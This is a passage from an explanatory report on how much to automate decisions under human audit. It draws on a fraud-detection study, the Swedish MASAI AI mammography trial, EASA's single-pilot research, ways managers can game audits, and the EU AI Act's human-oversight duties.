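| Audit rate | Analysts decide | Analysts audit | Total human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.2% | 3.8% | 27.0% |
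| 10% | 14.7% | 8.5% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 11.9% | 17.6% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 10.9% | 26.7% | 37.6% |

Halving the audit rate from 10% to 5% increased the total workload, because there was too little evidence to justify automating as many payments. Above 10%, the extra audits took much more time than they saved. A manager who cuts audits to save staff time may therefore need more staff, but only if the rules send unproven cases back to people. Without such a rule, cutting audits always appears to save staff time.

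The best audit rate varies. On two other data sets, of European card payments and Bitcoin transactions, a 20% rate gave the lowest workload when results arrived immediately. With a three-period delay, low audit rates left analysts reviewing nearly everything. On the card data, analysts reviewed 46% of transactions on average but all of them in the worst 5% of periods, so a bank that hired only enough analysts for the average would have too few in those periods.

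Choosing D is the hardest part, and the data cannot settle it. The study proves that no set of past audits can guarantee today's error rate without an assumption about how fast the rate can change, since the outcomes of the latest transactions are still unknown. On the online payments, raising D from zero to 1% of the error limit per day cut the automation rate from 84.4% to 53.0%, and at 5% the system could automate nothing. But setting D too low is dangerous. In a simulation where the true error rate was slightly above the limit, the procedure wrongly allowed automation at most 4% of the time with the correct D, but up to 61% of the time with half that value.

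No single expiry period suits every system. The study predicted that all cases in a set of synthetic bank account applications would return to human review at the highest D tested, but 99% stayed automated.

The audits and delays were simulated and no analysts took part, so these results are little evidence of how a real fraud team would behave. The limit also applies to the number of errors, regardless of their size. In the card data, fraud's share of the money approved was about three times its share of the transactions approved. A company worried about losses would need a second limit, in dollars.

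### Random assignment in Swedish breast screening

An audit finds only the errors that a checker can recognise at the time. If a radiologist overlooks a faint tumour on an X-ray, a second radiologist may overlook it too. Random assignment, which Meta could use for its code changes, can reveal such errors because it compares the cases' later outcomes.

A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used AI software to decide how many radiologists would read each screening examination. Two radiologists normally read every screening X-ray in Sweden. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and one radiologist read the others. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

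Researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening between April 2021 and December 2022 (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, 2026). The women attended four sites in southwest Sweden (*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, 2025). AI-supported screening required 48,444 fewer readings, a reduction of 44.2% (DocWire News, *AI Screening Accuracy in MASAI Trial Reduced Screen-Reading Time for Mammography*).

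A fall in workload would have looked the same even if the AI had missed many cancers, so the trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a clear screening result, either before the next screening is due or within two years. The detection rates in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, and the other figures come from Gommers and colleagues.

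| Outcome | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, according to Nordic Life Science's *AI*. The difference could easily be due to chance. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The confidence interval ran from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, so AI-supported screening met that standard. The trial does not establish that it reduces interval cancers. An 18% increase would mean about one more interval cancer per 3,000 women.

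Some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm, so finding more is not always a benefit. The expert panel thinks the benefit here was probably real, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the researchers' interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. Radiologists using AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, and those without it found 5.1. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was good evidence that AI had not reduced detection.

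The trial is now complete, and Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening. At least one radiologist still read every examination in the trial, so strictly speaking the automation rate was zero. The results support replacing the second reader for most women. The trial did not test removing the first reader too, so a region would need another trial before doing that.

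### One pilot at the controls

In aviation, a similar test led the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to hold back from allowing fewer pilots at the controls. European rules require two pilots on large passenger aircraft. Manufacturers proposed letting one fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, because cockpits are already highly automated. EASA commissioned research into whether this would be as safe as flying with both at the controls.

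*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes an experiment from September 2024 in which nine crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator. The first officer flew alone while the captain waited outside. In one scenario a passenger became gradually more ill, and in the other two hydraulic systems failed. The first officer could call back the captain, who returned in about two minutes. But the captain was not allowed to act or take part in decisions until 15 minutes after the call, because people who have just woken up think less clearly.

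In 8 of the 18 runs, the first officer diverted to another airport without waiting for the captain. In four of those, the crew chose a different airport once the captain was back on duty. One first officer had picked Lisbon, where the aircraft would have had to land with a strong tailwind. The airport later closed because of the wind. Another first officer switched off the autopilot by accident and noticed only because a warning came on. In 11 of the 18 runs, the captain broke the 15-minute rule. Several pilots said the rule felt artificial and would not work in practice.

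Nine crews are too few to estimate how often such mistakes would happen, and the study had no comparison group with two pilots in the cockpit throughout. The captains also had not actually been asleep. The broken rule is still informative, because a captain who had just woken to a real emergency would probably find it even harder to sit and watch.

The project's final assessment, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), concludes that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". In one simulation, a second pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was incapacitated, and existing sensors are less reliable than a pilot. No system could replace the second pilot's checks on the first pilot's decisions. Pilots can be groggy for up to 35 minutes after sleep. The pilot flying also could not leave the seat for up to two and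 a half hours, while healthy pilots go to the toilet a little more than every two hours on average.

This conclusion is weaker than a finding that the plan is dangerous. The manufacturers had not shared details of their planned systems, so the researchers mostly had to judge today's cockpits. But EASA required evidence of safety before widening the scope of automation, and without it the second pilot stayed in place.

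The pilots also worried about cost pressure. If airlines later used the extra rest to schedule longer flights, waking the captain early could make the crew run out of permitted working hours and have to divert. First officers would then have a strong reason to let the captain sleep.

EASA has since focused its rulemaking on new cockpit technology for flights with two pilots. It will consider smaller crews only if that technology proves beneficial in normal two-pilot operations. This is the same approach as auditing the low band while people still review every case. Airlines have to wait for any savings, perhaps for many years, but the evidence comes from flights that keep the safety margin of a second pilot.

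### Can managers game the measures?

Once an audit determines how much a system may do, managers have a reason to influence the result. The simplest way is to repeat the audit and report the best result. A system at the break-even point has a 5% chance of passing a single audit, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. Managers can also define errors narrowly, give auditors too little time, or leave difficult cases out of the sample.

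The fraud study's guarantee has similar weaknesses. It fails if analysts do not choose the audited transactions at random, or if they look at the errors before deciding which weeks of evidence to use. To pick the best of ten periods, they would have to apply a much stricter statistical standard to each one.

Some of this is easy to prevent. Software can draw the sample, and before the audit begins the company can record the sample size, the permitted errors and the date. The auditors can report to somebody who has no target for the automation rate, in line with Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to separate tasks that compete for effort. Planting errors in the sample makes it harder for auditors to rush unnoticed.

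These precautions would mainly help when people believe the system works and always give it the benefit of the doubt. They would not stop a manager who was prepared to falsify records, but that problem is less common.

### Do audits delay real benefits?

Limiting AI to one group during a trial can withhold a benefit from the other. If AI support had been available to every woman in the MASAI trial, radiologists might have found about 70 more cancers at screening in the comparison group. Almost five years passed between the first screening and the publication of the main result. But the researchers did not know at the start whether the AI would help, and if it had missed cancers, the comparison group would have been better off.

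Whether a company should wait before automating depends on the stakes and on how confident it already is. Suppose it believes that a band is low-risk but fears that the risk may be medium. Automating the band a month early gains $85,000 if the company is right and loses $275,000 if it is wrong. The company should therefore start at once and audit while the system runs if it is more than about 76% sure that the band is low-risk, and wait if it is less sure.

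The calculation assumes that the company can reverse its decision after a month and that it counts everyone's losses. Auditing during use is reasonable for spoiled-food claims because an insurer can correct a wrong payment. The evidence should come before the system is used when an error could cause a plane crash or wrongly refuse a treatment, since a crash cannot be undone and the patient may not recover.

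### Legal duties of human review

A law can also require human involvement, regardless of an organisation's own figures. The EU's AI Act does this for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

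In December 2026, these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets these dates:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
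| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |

The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Other systems already on the market when the duties begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A company could therefore introduce a system in 2027 and avoid the duties until it significantly changes the design. Much may depend on whether regulators treat a higher risk threshold as a design change.

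Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has restricted decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. European data protection authorities have said that token human involvement does not exempt a decision from this restriction.

Organisations can meet such duties with just a signature, much as Cigna's doctors signed refusals in batches. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, address part of this problem. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement does not remove a system's high-risk status under the draft. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives the example of software that ranks job applicants, which remains high-risk even if a manager signs off the final choice.

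This prevents companies from using a signature to escape the Act, but it does not ensure that the person signing has read anything. The Act sets no minimum time per case and no share of errors that reviewers must catch, though regulators could ask for both. A company whose reviewers caught 80 of 100 planted errors would have much better evidence of oversight than one with a complete set of signatures.

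A duty to review every case can also be too strict. In the four-band example, it would force the company to review its two safest bands, where review costs far more than it saves. Unless the company hired more reviewers, its existing ones would have less time for the medium and high bands, where almost all of the errors are. A legal duty is easier to defend where the loss is hard to express in money, as when an agency accuses someone of owing a debt and that person deserves a hearing.
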